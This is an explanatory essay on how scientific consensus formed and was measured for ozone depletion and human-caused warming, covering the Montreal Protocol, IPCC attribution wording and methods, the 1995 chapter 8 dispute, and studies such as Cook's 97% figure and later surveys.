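The Panel released its main findings on March 15, 1988. Much of the decline in the satellite data came from the faulty instrument, but a smaller decline was real. Between 1969 and 1986 ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0%, depending on latitude, and by up to about 6% in winter. Earlier analysts had missed this partly because they looked for a single year-round trend, which diluted the winter loss. Their data had also ended before much of the decline occurred.

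The Panel judged that the evidence strongly indicated human-made chlorine as the main cause of ozone loss over Antarctica. It was more cautious about the rest of the world, where CFCs might explain all or only part of the decline. This difference in confidence persisted for years. A later fact sheet from GDRC, a development research centre, says without qualification that human-made chlorine and bromine cause the Antarctic hole, but only that the "weight of scientific evidence suggests" they explain much of the loss at middle latitudes.

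Industry quickly accepted the Panel's findings. Within two weeks Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer, announced that it would stop making the gases. Fifteen producers then funded a study of possible substitutes by more than fifty scientists. The international ozone assessment of 1989 drew on it extensively. Tobacco companies, by contrast, disputed the Surgeon General's 1964 finding for decades. CFC makers had an easier choice because they could sell the replacements.

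### A treaty before the cause was settled

Some governments had acted on the 1974 hypothesis long before anyone measured a loss of ozone. In 1975 a US federal task force concluded that restrictions on CFCs would seem necessary unless new evidence removed the cause for concern, which reversed the usual burden of proof. American agencies began to phase out CFC spray cans while the Academy was still advising delay, and the ban took effect in 1978. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* describes most European countries and Japan as more cautious at the time. They had access to the same science, so the difference in policy cannot show how many scientists agreed.

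In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut production. On September 16, 1987, they adopted the Montreal Protocol. Developed countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They also agreed to freeze their consumption of halons, related gases that contain bromine. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) explains that developing countries received a grace period during which they could increase their use.

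On the day delegates adopted the Protocol, the ER-2 flew through the Antarctic vortex and recorded the clearest evidence yet that ozone fell where ClO rose. NASA announced the campaign's preliminary results two weeks later, and the Trends Panel gave its judgement six months after the adoption.

Governments therefore agreed to halve CFC use before any official body had attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs. But by then the chlorine cycle had been accepted science for a decade, the 1985 assessment had given them a shared projection, and the results from McMurdo already favoured chlorine as the cause. Negotiators relied on the projection of gradual global loss because nobody could yet explain the hole, but they all knew the hole existed, and it very likely influenced them.

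Costs also affected the position of American CFC producers. They had already lost their spray-can market, and in 1986 they began to support international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them alone.

Scientists' agreement on the cause made the largest difference to what governments did next. While the evidence was incomplete, governments had accepted only partial limits, and a 50% cut would have slowed the accumulation of chlorine without reversing it. In London in 1990, after the Trends Panel and the 1989 assessment, when scientists agreed that the gases were already causing serious damage, governments tightened the schedule, added ten more CFCs and agreed to end production in developed countries by 2000.

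### The latest assessment

The Protocol requires governments to review its controls using regular scientific assessments, which WMO and UNEP now sponsor every four years. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the Executive Summary of the newest edition is already out and the full report is due at the end of December 2026. Hundreds of scientists wrote or reviewed it. It covers the gases, the state of the ozone layer and the newer concern of how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone.

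The procedure is more elaborate than it was in 1985. Under the timetable that NOAA published for the 2026 edition, authors had until January to finish their second drafts, which went to outside reviewers in April. A panel then met in Geneva for five days in July to go through the Executive Summary. Authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by June 1.

The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

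The projected recovery dates are still changing, as the Academy's estimates did. In 2006 assessors expected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes to return to their pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they expected this to happen in 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the later date to changes in the models, unexpected emissions, leaks from old equipment and the legal use of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of feedstock production now escapes, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. At that rate, recovery over the middle latitudes could come about seven years later.

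The size of the ozone hole also varies from year to year with the weather. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong polar vortex kept more of the air cold. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the atmosphere still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

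## How did the IPCC come to call human-caused warming unequivocal?

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC did not expect scientists to detect a stronger greenhouse effect with certainty for at least a decade. In its sixth, in 2021, it stated as fact that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Each of the four reports in between had an attribution statement, in which the panel stated how much of an observed change was due to a named cause and how sure it was. The panel grew more confident each time, but the claim also changed, so the rise in confidence is harder to interpret than it looks.

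### Warnings before 1988

Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C, but he had no measured warming to explain. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, combined readings from about 200 weather stations and concluded that the world had warmed by roughly a quarter of a degree in fifty years. He attributed much of the warming to burning fuel, but most meteorologists were unconvinced. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the available climate models and estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. The panel was confident about the mechanism but did not claim that anyone had yet detected the effect.

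WMO and UNEP, which also sponsored the ozone assessments, founded the IPCC in 1988. According to testimony to the House Science Committee (2010), its goals were to assess the science, evaluate the effects of climate change and formulate responses. Scientists had begun to call for limits on emissions, but governments did not want to restrain their biggest industries on the word of a few researchers. The historian Spencer Weart explains in *Madrid 1995* that governments appointed the delegates and required decisions by consensus, so a single country could block a conclusion. To Weart, these rules seemed likely to prevent action, and governments may have intended that.

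### From first draft to approved summary

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, the bureau that selects the authors should aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and normally at least two authors from developing countries. The authors assess published work rather than do new research for the report, and they must describe any competing view that has significant scientific support.

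Drafts go through three rounds of comment. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments then comment on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most politicians and journalists rely on. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who took no part in writing it and check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies afterwards.

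The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to NEI Magazine. They received more than 70,000 comments, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. Errors can still get through, as a false claim about Himalayan glaciers did in 2007.

Governments "approve" the summary of a report, which means that delegates discuss and agree on every line. They only "accept" the chapters, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed the text line by line. An accepted report must carry the words "not approved in detail" on its cover.

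An oil exporter that has approved a sentence about the cause of warming cannot easily dismiss it later, even though government approval is not evidence about physics. Similarly, the tobacco industry could hardly call the 1964 committee biased after vetting its members. The approval procedure also encourages caution. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, described that year's main finding as a "lowest-common-denominator consensus view", and some critics think the IPCC understates risks as a result.

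### What "likely" means in an IPCC report

IPCC authors express how sure they are in standard terms, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out for all the author teams. Terms for likelihood correspond to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
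| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". In 2001 they did not overlap, and "likely" meant 66–90%. The probabilities can come from statistics, model results or the authors' judgement.

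Confidence is a separate scale with five levels, from very low to very high. The level depends on how good the evidence is and how much researchers agree, and it does not correspond to a probability. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact without using either scale.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each member write down an estimate before discussion starts. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from incomplete understanding. The ozone assessments had this problem because every model omitted the same reactions on cloud particles.

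### How researchers attribute warming to a cause

The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that unequivocally attributing climate change to a cause would require controlled experiments on the climate, which are impossible. Researchers cannot rerun the twentieth century without its emissions, so they use climate models to work out how each possible cause would have changed temperatures, then look for those patterns, or fingerprints, in measured temperatures.

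Edwards and Schneider describe how the patterns differ. A brighter sun would warm the surface, the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Sulphate particles from burning coal and oil reflect sunlight, so they cool mainly the northern hemisphere, especially in summer and during the day.

Stratospheric cooling is less conclusive evidence of greenhouse warming than it seems, because ozone loss also cools the stratosphere. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) states that ozone depletion was extremely likely the main cause of cooling in the lower stratosphere between 1979 and the mid-1990s.

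The standard method is a regression, which finds the combination of patterns that best matches the measurements:

*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + ε

Here *y* is the observed change, usually in temperature, divided up by place and period. Each *x* is the pattern that models produce for one cause, such as greenhouse gases. The remainder, ε, is internal variability, meaning the climate's natural fluctuations when nothing outside is pushing it. Each β is a scaling factor, the number by which researchers have to multiply a modelled pattern to match the measurements best. They find it in four steps:

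1. They run models with one group of causes at a time, such as greenhouse gases alone or the sun and volcanoes alone. Averaging several runs removes most of the chance fluctuations.
2. They run the models for long periods with no outside changes, to see how much the climate fluctuates by itself.
3. They fit the scaling factors, giving less weight to places and periods with large natural fluctuations. If the patterns are the columns of a matrix *X*, and a covariance matrix *C* describes the fluctuations, the estimate is β = (*X*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*y*.
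4. They check that the remainder is about as large as the natural fluctuations in the models.

Suppose a model simulates 1.3°C of human-caused warming, and the scaling factor is 0.8, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.05. The interval excludes zero, so researchers have detected the human fingerprint. It also includes 1, so the size of the model's response is consistent with the measurements. The estimate of human-caused warming is 0.8 × 1.3, or about 1.04°C. If the interval were 0.3 to 0.7, researchers would still have detected the fingerprint, but they would conclude that the model overestimates the response. If it were −0.2 to 1.3, they would not have detected the fingerprint.

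Detecting a change means showing that natural fluctuations are unlikely to explain it. Attributing the change also requires showing that it is consistent with the expected effect of the proposed causes, and inconsistent with plausible explanations that leave out an important one of those causes.

The method depends heavily on models. If the models underestimate natural fluctuations, researchers can detect a fingerprint that is not there. *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed* (2021), an essay on climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, argues that the check in step 4 cannot show whether the regression is valid. The IPCC's 2021 chapter on human influence accepts that simulated fluctuations need careful checking. It also advises placing less confidence in an attribution if modellers have adjusted their model to reproduce past temperatures.

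The main conclusion does not depend on one version of the regression. The same chapter cites studies that used other statistical methods and also found that humans caused most of the warming. One study found that leaving out the weighting in step 3 made little difference to detection. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact amount of human-caused warming than on whether humans are the main cause. But the other methods are not fully independent, since nearly all of them use climate models.

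### Six statements in thirty-one years

| Year | Wording | Stated probability | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "Unequivocal detection" of a stronger greenhouse effect "is not likely for a decade or more" | None | First report; natural fluctuations could still explain the measured warming |
| 1995 | The "balance of evidence suggests" a "discernible human influence" on climate | None | Models included sulphate particles, and researchers compared patterns as well as global averages |
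| 2001 | "Most of the observed warming over the last 50 years" is "likely" due to greenhouse gases | 66–90% | Longer records, reconstructions of the past thousand years, and better estimates of natural influences |
| 2007 | "Most of the observed increase" in temperature since the mid-20th century is "very likely" due to human-made greenhouse gases | Over 90% | Human fingerprints in the oceans and on individual continents; corrected satellite data closer to surface readings |
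| 2013 | "Extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" of warming since the mid-20th century | 95–100% | Better models, and clearer human influence on ice, sea level and rainfall |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | None; stated as fact | More warming, and enough understanding of uncertainty to attribute warming since 1850–1900 |

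The advance between 1990 and 1995 came mostly from better use of models. According to Edwards and Schneider, models that included only carbon dioxide showed about 1°C of warming over the previous century, twice the observed amount, and put too much of it in the northern hemisphere. When researchers added sulphate particles, much of the mismatch disappeared, and the modelled and observed patterns grew more alike over the decades. There was still roughly a 10% chance that the match was a coincidence. Schneider, a climate scientist who took part in the assessment, also considered evidence from tree rings and ice cores, and judged it 80 to 90% likely that the warming was not natural. On the 2001 scale, that would have counted as "likely".

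In 1995 the panel claimed only that human influence on the climate was discernible. In 2001 it made the much stronger claim that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and it gave a probability for the first time. From 2001 to 2013 the claim stayed roughly the same while the probability rose.

In 2013 the IPCC judged it "extremely likely", meaning at least 95% probable, that humans had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. In its 2021 headline, the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that humans had caused warming, but did not specify how much. Part of the increase in certainty therefore comes from making a weaker claim.

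Allan and colleagues estimate the human and natural contributions to warming separately, and their figures suggest that natural causes contributed little. The world was 1.06°C warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900, and their best estimate of the human contribution is 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. They estimate that the sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by no more than 0.1°C in either direction.

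The IPCC had said that unequivocal attribution would require a controlled experiment, which nobody had run. The authors instead used the rule that lets them state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. According to Carbon Brief, Ed Hawkins, one of the authors, told reporters that "we cannot be any more certain" and that every government had agreed to the wording.

### The dispute over chapter 8

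The 1995 sentence caused the most trouble. Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid that November to approve the summary. John Houghton, who co-chaired the meeting, recalled in *Nature* in 2008 that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to call the new evidence "preliminary" instead of "more convincing", as the draft had it. Delegates argued over the phrase for an hour and a half. The two countries lost, and the delegates agreed to record their dissent in a footnote, which the two countries later asked to withdraw. A British delegate suggested the word "discernible" shortly before the conference centre closed for the night, and the other delegates applauded.

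The summary drew on chapter 8, which covered detection and attribution. The chapter's lead author was Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Several countries objected to the chapter, and Kenya's only delegate proposed dropping it. He then joined a group of delegates and authors who spent most of a day revising the text, and afterwards told the meeting he was satisfied. Saudi Arabia led the opposition but sent nobody to the group, according to Edwards and Schneider.

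The meeting accepted the chapter on the understanding that its authors would revise it to reflect the discussion. Santer told *Physics Today*, a magazine of the American Institute of Physics, that he spent two days in an English hotel room going through the comments and making the changes. The full IPCC accepted the report in Rome in December, and it came out the following June.

On June 12, 1996, the Wall Street Journal published *A Major Deception on Global Warming* by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Seitz charged that someone had changed or deleted more than 15 sections of chapter 8 after the scientists had accepted it. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He quoted sentences that he said had been removed, including one stating that no study to date had "positively attributed all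 or part" of the observed change to human causes. The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, had already made similar accusations.

Santer and 40 other scientists replied that IPCC rules required them to respond to the comments. In their letter, which appears in full in UCAR's *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), they pointed out that Seitz had not attended the Madrid meeting and had contacted none of the chapter's lead authors. About a fifth of the published chapter still dealt with uncertainties. The IPCC's leaders added that, before the meeting, the US government had asked for the chapters to stay open until the Madrid discussions ended. The newspaper printed Santer's letter without the names of his 40 co-signatories and cut the IPCC leaders' letter by more than half.

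Edwards and Schneider defended Santer, though Schneider was not neutral because he had signed the reply. But they found that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its acceptance, and that nobody reviewed Santer's final version. None of the 96 governments supported Seitz's complaint. *Nature* called the coalition's analysis politically motivated but said the edits might have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of arguments that supported the report's conclusions.

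The order of events is the best evidence against the charge of deception. The October draft, from which Seitz quoted the deleted sentences, already concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate". Governments approved the "balance of evidence" sentence in Madrid before Santer made his edits. The deletions therefore cannot have produced the finding, though they may have made the chapter sound more confident.

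Fred Singer, a physicist and prominent sceptic, had a better objection, which was that a summary should follow the science beneath it. IPCC officials had explained that the edits made the chapter agree with the summary. Apart from minor editorial corrections, the current rules let authors change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and require them to list those changes in writing. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* (2021) has such a list, which it calls "trickle backs". Anyone can now see what has changed, but authors still edit chapters to match the summary, which is what Singer objected to.

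### What the 2021 consensus leaves open

Agreement is strongest on the mechanism. Allan and colleagues state without qualification that human activities caused the rise in greenhouse gases since about 1750.

The IPCC's confidence in human influence on changes that have already happened varies from one part of the climate to another. It considers it virtually certain that greenhouse gases are the main driver of changes in hot and cold extremes worldwide. It considers it very likely that humans are the main cause of the retreat of glaciers, but only "likely" that they are the main cause of heavier rainfall over land. Evidence of human influence on Antarctica's loss of ice was still limited in 2021, and scientists could not explain with models why the sea ice around Antarctica had not shrunk by 2020. The IPCC found no human effect on El Niño beyond natural variation.

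Future warming depends on emissions and on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The IPCC's *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers* give a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The Charney panel's range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, so four decades of research halved its width and moved its centre only slightly.

The report is much less definite about catastrophic outcomes. According to the United Nations' summary of the findings, *Fast Facts* (2021), ice sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean circulation are less likely than the main projections but "cannot be ruled out". Even these are physical events, and the 2021 consensus includes no judgement that warming will cause civilisation to collapse.

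## How is agreement among scientists measured?

The IPCC's authors and member governments agree that humans have warmed the planet. Researchers have tried to measure how many other scientists agree by rating published papers, surveying scientists, and mapping which papers cite which. Published figures for climate change range from 0.3% to more than 99%, mainly because the studies count different statements as agreement and divide by different totals.

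### Rating published papers

For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Oreskes, 2004), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes analysed the abstracts of 928 papers published from 1993 to 2003 to check whether official reports and statements by scientific societies had played down legitimate dissent. About 75% endorsed the view that humans are changing the climate, assessed the effects of climate change, or proposed ways to limit it, and Oreskes counted all three kinds as accepting that view. The other 25% dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position, so none of the 928 papers disagreed with it.

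Oreskes's 75% depends on assuming that some authors who never mentioned the cause of warming accept that humans are responsible. Someone who studies how warmer water affects fish probably does accept this, but can write the paper without any opinion on it. The choice of search term also matters. Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) explained that Oreskes had searched for "global climate change", although her article said "climate change", which finds far more papers.

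Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) rated a much larger sample in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. John Cook recruited 24 volunteers through Skeptical Science, a website that defends the consensus on climate change. The team searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing its authors, journal or date. The pairs disagreed about a third of the abstracts at first and about 16% after comparing their reasons. Another person settled the remaining disagreements.

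The volunteers used a seven-point scale. Cook and colleagues merged the levels into three groups for their article, to which Hobbs (2015) objected on Judith Curry's blog. Econlib, an economics website, listed the separate counts from the released data:

| Level | Position in the abstract | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | Humans are causing warming, with no figure for how much | 922 |
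| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 |
| 4 | No position, or the cause is uncertain | 7,970 |
| 5 | Implies that humans have had little effect | 54 |
| 6 | Rejects or plays down human influence, with no figure | 15 |
| 7 | Humans have caused less than half of the warming | 9 |

To distinguish abstracts that took no position from those that expressed uncertainty, the team reread 1,000 of the level 4 abstracts. Five expressed uncertainty about the cause, so the team estimated that about 40 in the whole group did. Subtracting those 40 left 7,930 abstracts with no position, compared with 3,896 endorsements and 78 rejections.

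### What the 97% is a percentage of

These counts produce very different percentages:

| Counted as agreement | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All endorsements (3,896) | All abstracts (11,944) | 32.6% |
| All endorsements (3,896) | Abstracts that endorse, reject or express uncertainty (4,014) | 97.1% |
| Explicit endorsements (986) | Explicit endorsements and rejections (1,010) | 97.6% |
| "Humans are the main cause" (64) | Levels 1 and 7 only (73) | 88% |
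| "Humans are the main cause" (64) | All abstracts (11,944) | 0.5% |
| Everything except rejections (11,866) | All abstracts (11,944) | 99.3% |

The 97% figure for agreement on human-caused warming leaves out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position on the cause. Cook and colleagues argue that scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept, so abstracts would be expected to omit the cause of warming once that question was settled. They also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Among papers whose abstracts took no position, the authors rated 54% as endorsing the view that humans are causing warming. But only 14% of the authors contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more willing to take part.

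The authors' ratings also included more dissent. For the 2,142 papers that authors rated themselves, the volunteers had found 12 rejections and 791 endorsements in the abstracts, while the authors reported 39 rejections and 1,342 endorsements. By the authors' ratings, endorsements still made up 97.2% of the papers that took a position.

The scale treats the two sides unequally. If an author thinks humans caused 30% of the warming, a paper that gives this figure is rated level 7, but one that says only that emissions contribute to warming is rated level 2. The 97% is therefore good evidence that scientists agree humans are warming the planet, but weaker evidence that they agree humans caused most of the warming. For the stronger claim, Skeptical Science counts 65 of 75 abstracts (87%) in agreement, and 228 of 237 papers (96%) when authors rated their own papers.

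When Cook and colleagues applied their stricter rules to almost the same papers as Oreskes, they found that 28% endorsed human-caused warming, compared with her 75%. Like her, they found no rejections. When so few papers dissent, the count depends heavily on who does the rating. Another researcher, Schulte, had rated 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 and reported that 6% rejected the consensus, six papers explicitly, while Cook's volunteers found no explicit rejections in a similar set.

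In the latest large study, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) examined a random 3,000 of 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. They then searched the full set for words that sceptical authors tend to use, and found 28 sceptical papers. They concluded that the consensus is even higher, at over 99%.

Lynas and colleagues express the consensus as a share of all papers, including those that take no position, so their figure does not show a rise from 97%. Cook's data, treated the same way, give 99.3%. The share of papers that reject human-caused warming is a fairer comparison, and it fell from about 0.7% to 0.1%.

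### What the critics got right and wrong

*Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015) put the consensus at 0.3%. It counted only abstracts that explicitly state that humans caused most of the warming since 1950. Monckton, one of the four authors, wrote in a blog post, *The 0.3% "Consensus"*, that 23 of the 64 abstracts at level 1 did not belong there. The group divided the remaining 41 by all 11,944 abstracts.

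The same arithmetic would put dissent below 0.1%, since nine abstracts were at level 7. A percentage calculated this way mostly reflects how seldom scientists state a figure for the human share in an abstract. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, replied that Legates's group had ignored more than 3,800 endorsements. Monckton has a fair point that nobody should attribute to scientists a belief they have never expressed, but that is a reason to ask them rather than to count their silence as a lack of agreement.

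The economist Richard Tol made a more detailed case. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, recalculated the consensus as 91%, in these steps:

1. He inferred from the volunteers' disagreements that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong.
2. He noticed that when volunteers corrected a rating, they moved it towards rejection more often than towards endorsement.
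3. He assumed that the remaining errors followed this average pattern at every level. Of the 7,970 abstracts at level 4, about 530 would then be wrong, and 55% of those, or 293, would really be rejections.
4. This raised the number of rejections from 78 to 379.

The third step fails because many of the corrections towards rejection had only moved an abstract from endorsement to no position. When volunteers corrected an abstract that started with no position, they moved it to endorsement 98% of the time. *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) points out that Tol's method created about 300 rejections that no rater had seen. Using the volunteers' actual pattern of corrections, the consensus stays at about 97%.

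Tol's objection about subject matter is stronger. Most of the papers concern the effects of climate change or policies to limit it, and an economist who models a carbon tax has no special knowledge of why the planet is warming. People who doubt that humans are causing it are also less likely to study these topics. Tol calculated agreement of about 99% among papers on effects and policy, and 93 to 94% among papers on methods and past climates. Rejection was several times more common in the second group, though still rare.

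Tol also showed that the number of papers on effects and policy had grown faster than the number of other papers. That shift could explain the slight rise in agreement from 1991 to 2011 that Cook and colleagues had reported. He found no significant rise within either group.

Tol wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct". In his *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), he still asked for tests of differences between raters and an explanation of missing abstracts, but added that clarifying such points would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus".

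### Who counts as an expert

Surveys avoid the problem of abstracts that state no position, because researchers can ask scientists directly, but the researchers must decide which scientists to ask. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago reported a survey of Earth scientists at universities and government laboratories, mostly in the United States. They invited 10,257 people, and 3,146 (31%) responded. One question asked whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures.

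| Group | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists, who study ores and fuels | 47% (48 of 103) |
| US public, from a separate Gallup poll | 58% |
| Meteorologists | 64% (23 of 36) |
| All respondents | 82% |
| Climate scientists who published mainly on climate change | 97.4% (75 of 77) |

This survey's headline figure was also 97%, based on answers from 77 people. Even if they had been a random sample of such specialists, the true share could plausibly have been from about 91% to more than 99%. The question was also broad enough that someone who thought humans had caused a third of the warming could reasonably answer yes.

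Agreement might rise with specialisation because specialists know the evidence better. It might also rise because people choose specialisms whose claims they already believe. A survey of professional astrologers would find near-unanimous support for astrology, and limiting the survey to those who publish most would not make the result more informative. Defining experts narrowly excludes people who do not know the subject, but it can also exclude people who left the field, or never entered it, because they thought its claims were wrong.

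One way to distinguish between the explanations is to check whether scientists in neighbouring fields come to agree as evidence accumulates. When Doran and others repeated the survey ten years later, agreement among meteorologists had risen from 64% to 91%. The first figure came from only 36 people, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the rise is hard to explain by self-selection among specialists.

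Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, also asked respondents about a stronger claim, that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Of 153 people whose climate expertise the team had independently confirmed, 98.7% agreed. So did everyone in the smaller group who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019. Most people associate the 97% figure with this stronger claim, and the 2021 survey is better evidence for it than the 2009 survey.

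William Anderegg and colleagues tried another approach in 2010. They sorted 1,372 researchers who had signed public statements about climate change or written for the IPCC into those convinced and those unconvinced that humans were responsible, then compared how much each group had published. Figures in Scientific American show how much the result depends on the cut-off for inclusion. Requiring at least 20 climate papers removed about 80% of the unconvinced and left 93. This implies that the unconvinced were roughly a third of the original list. They were about a tenth of the more than 900 researchers counted in Stanford's summary of the analysis (2010), and 2.5%, or five people, of the 200 who had published most.

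These shares can't be used to estimate how many climate scientists are unconvinced, because the lists included only people who had taken a side in public. The analysis does show that the prominent doubters as a group had published much less climate research. Some critics questioned whether the two groups were distinct. Anderegg and his co-authors replied on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, that only three of the 1,372 researchers belonged to both, two of them because they had signed a statement they did not support. This reply answers the critics' objection but not the possibility that unpopular views are harder to publish, in which case a publication count would partly measure popularity.

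People who survey AI researchers must also choose whether to ask everyone who publishes in the field or only the much smaller number who study catastrophic risk.

### Reading agreement from citations

Ratings and surveys both need someone to judge what counts as an expert or an endorsement. In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman (2010) looked for a method that does not. They drew on the philosopher Bruno Latour's idea that an accepted fact becomes a "black box", which researchers use without reopening the argument behind it. While a claim is in dispute, rival camps should mostly cite their own members. Once it is accepted, citations should depend less on which camp a researcher belongs to.

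To measure this, researchers treat papers as points and citations as links. An algorithm looks for the division into communities that keeps as many links as possible inside a community. The standard score for the result is modularity:

*Q* = (share of links inside communities) − (share expected if links were random)

Suppose a literature divides into two equally well-linked halves. Random links would fall inside a half 50% of the time. If 90% of the actual links do so, *Q* is 0.4 and few links cross between the halves. If only 55% do, *Q* is 0.05 and the division hardly matters. Shwed and Bearman calculated the importance of such divisions over time and interpreted a decline as a sign that consensus was forming.

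They tried the method on six questions that scientists now regard as settled, including whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it does not), according to Grantome, a database of research grants. They then applied it to two live controversies, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman describe three patterns:

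- Climate research followed a spiral. Researchers settled questions quickly and moved on to new ones that the answers raised.
- Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical. Researchers kept returning to the same question.
- Research on vaccines and autism was flat. Scientists were not seriously divided, but kept responding to critics outside the field.

The flat pattern is useful for judging hazard warnings, because a steady supply of new papers on a suspected hazard can look like a scientific dispute when the pressure to study it comes from outside science. The cyclical pattern fits the long dispute with Fisher and Berkson over smoking.

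For climate change, the network analysis dates the consensus to the early 1990s, before the IPCC had attributed any warming to humans. These dates are compatible if climate scientists already shared a body of accepted work but had not yet established how much of the warming humans had caused. Citations can show that a field is not split into camps, but not which claim its members accept. Agreement that coffee is safe and agreement that smoking is deadly can produce the same network, so identifying the claim still requires reading the papers.

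Citation counts also don't show whether a paper is cited in agreement or in criticism. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, object that Shwed and Bearman treated every citation as a sign of agreement and a lack of citations as disagreement. That method would find agreement between groups that constantly attack each other's papers and disagreement between groups that study unrelated details.

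Research on HIV and AIDS illustrates the second problem. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* analysed two AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking articles that cited the same sources. Modularity generally rose over the period, even though scientists overwhelmingly agreed that HIV causes AIDS. Researchers had become more specialised, and virologists and social scientists had less reason to cite the same work. Modularity also dropped sharply when the journals began labelling articles by discipline, a change unrelated to scientists' views of the disease.

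### Asking thousands of scientists about one statement

All these methods are slow, and most research on a consensus starts after the argument is over. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, told Times Higher Education that no one knows exactly when scientists came to accept that smoking causes cancer. He proposed an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus to record shifts in scientific opinion as they happen.

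Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tested a way to survey scientists through their colleagues. They recruited a coordinator at each participating institution to email the scientists there, because they expected people to be more likely to answer a colleague than a stranger. The email linked to a "10 second survey", which asked scientists to rate one statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In June 2023 the group of 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists, about twice as many as Doran and Zimmerman had. Vickers and colleagues report a high response rate and few requests to be left out of future surveys, so they expect to be able to repeat the exercise many times. Repeated surveys could show when opinion changed.

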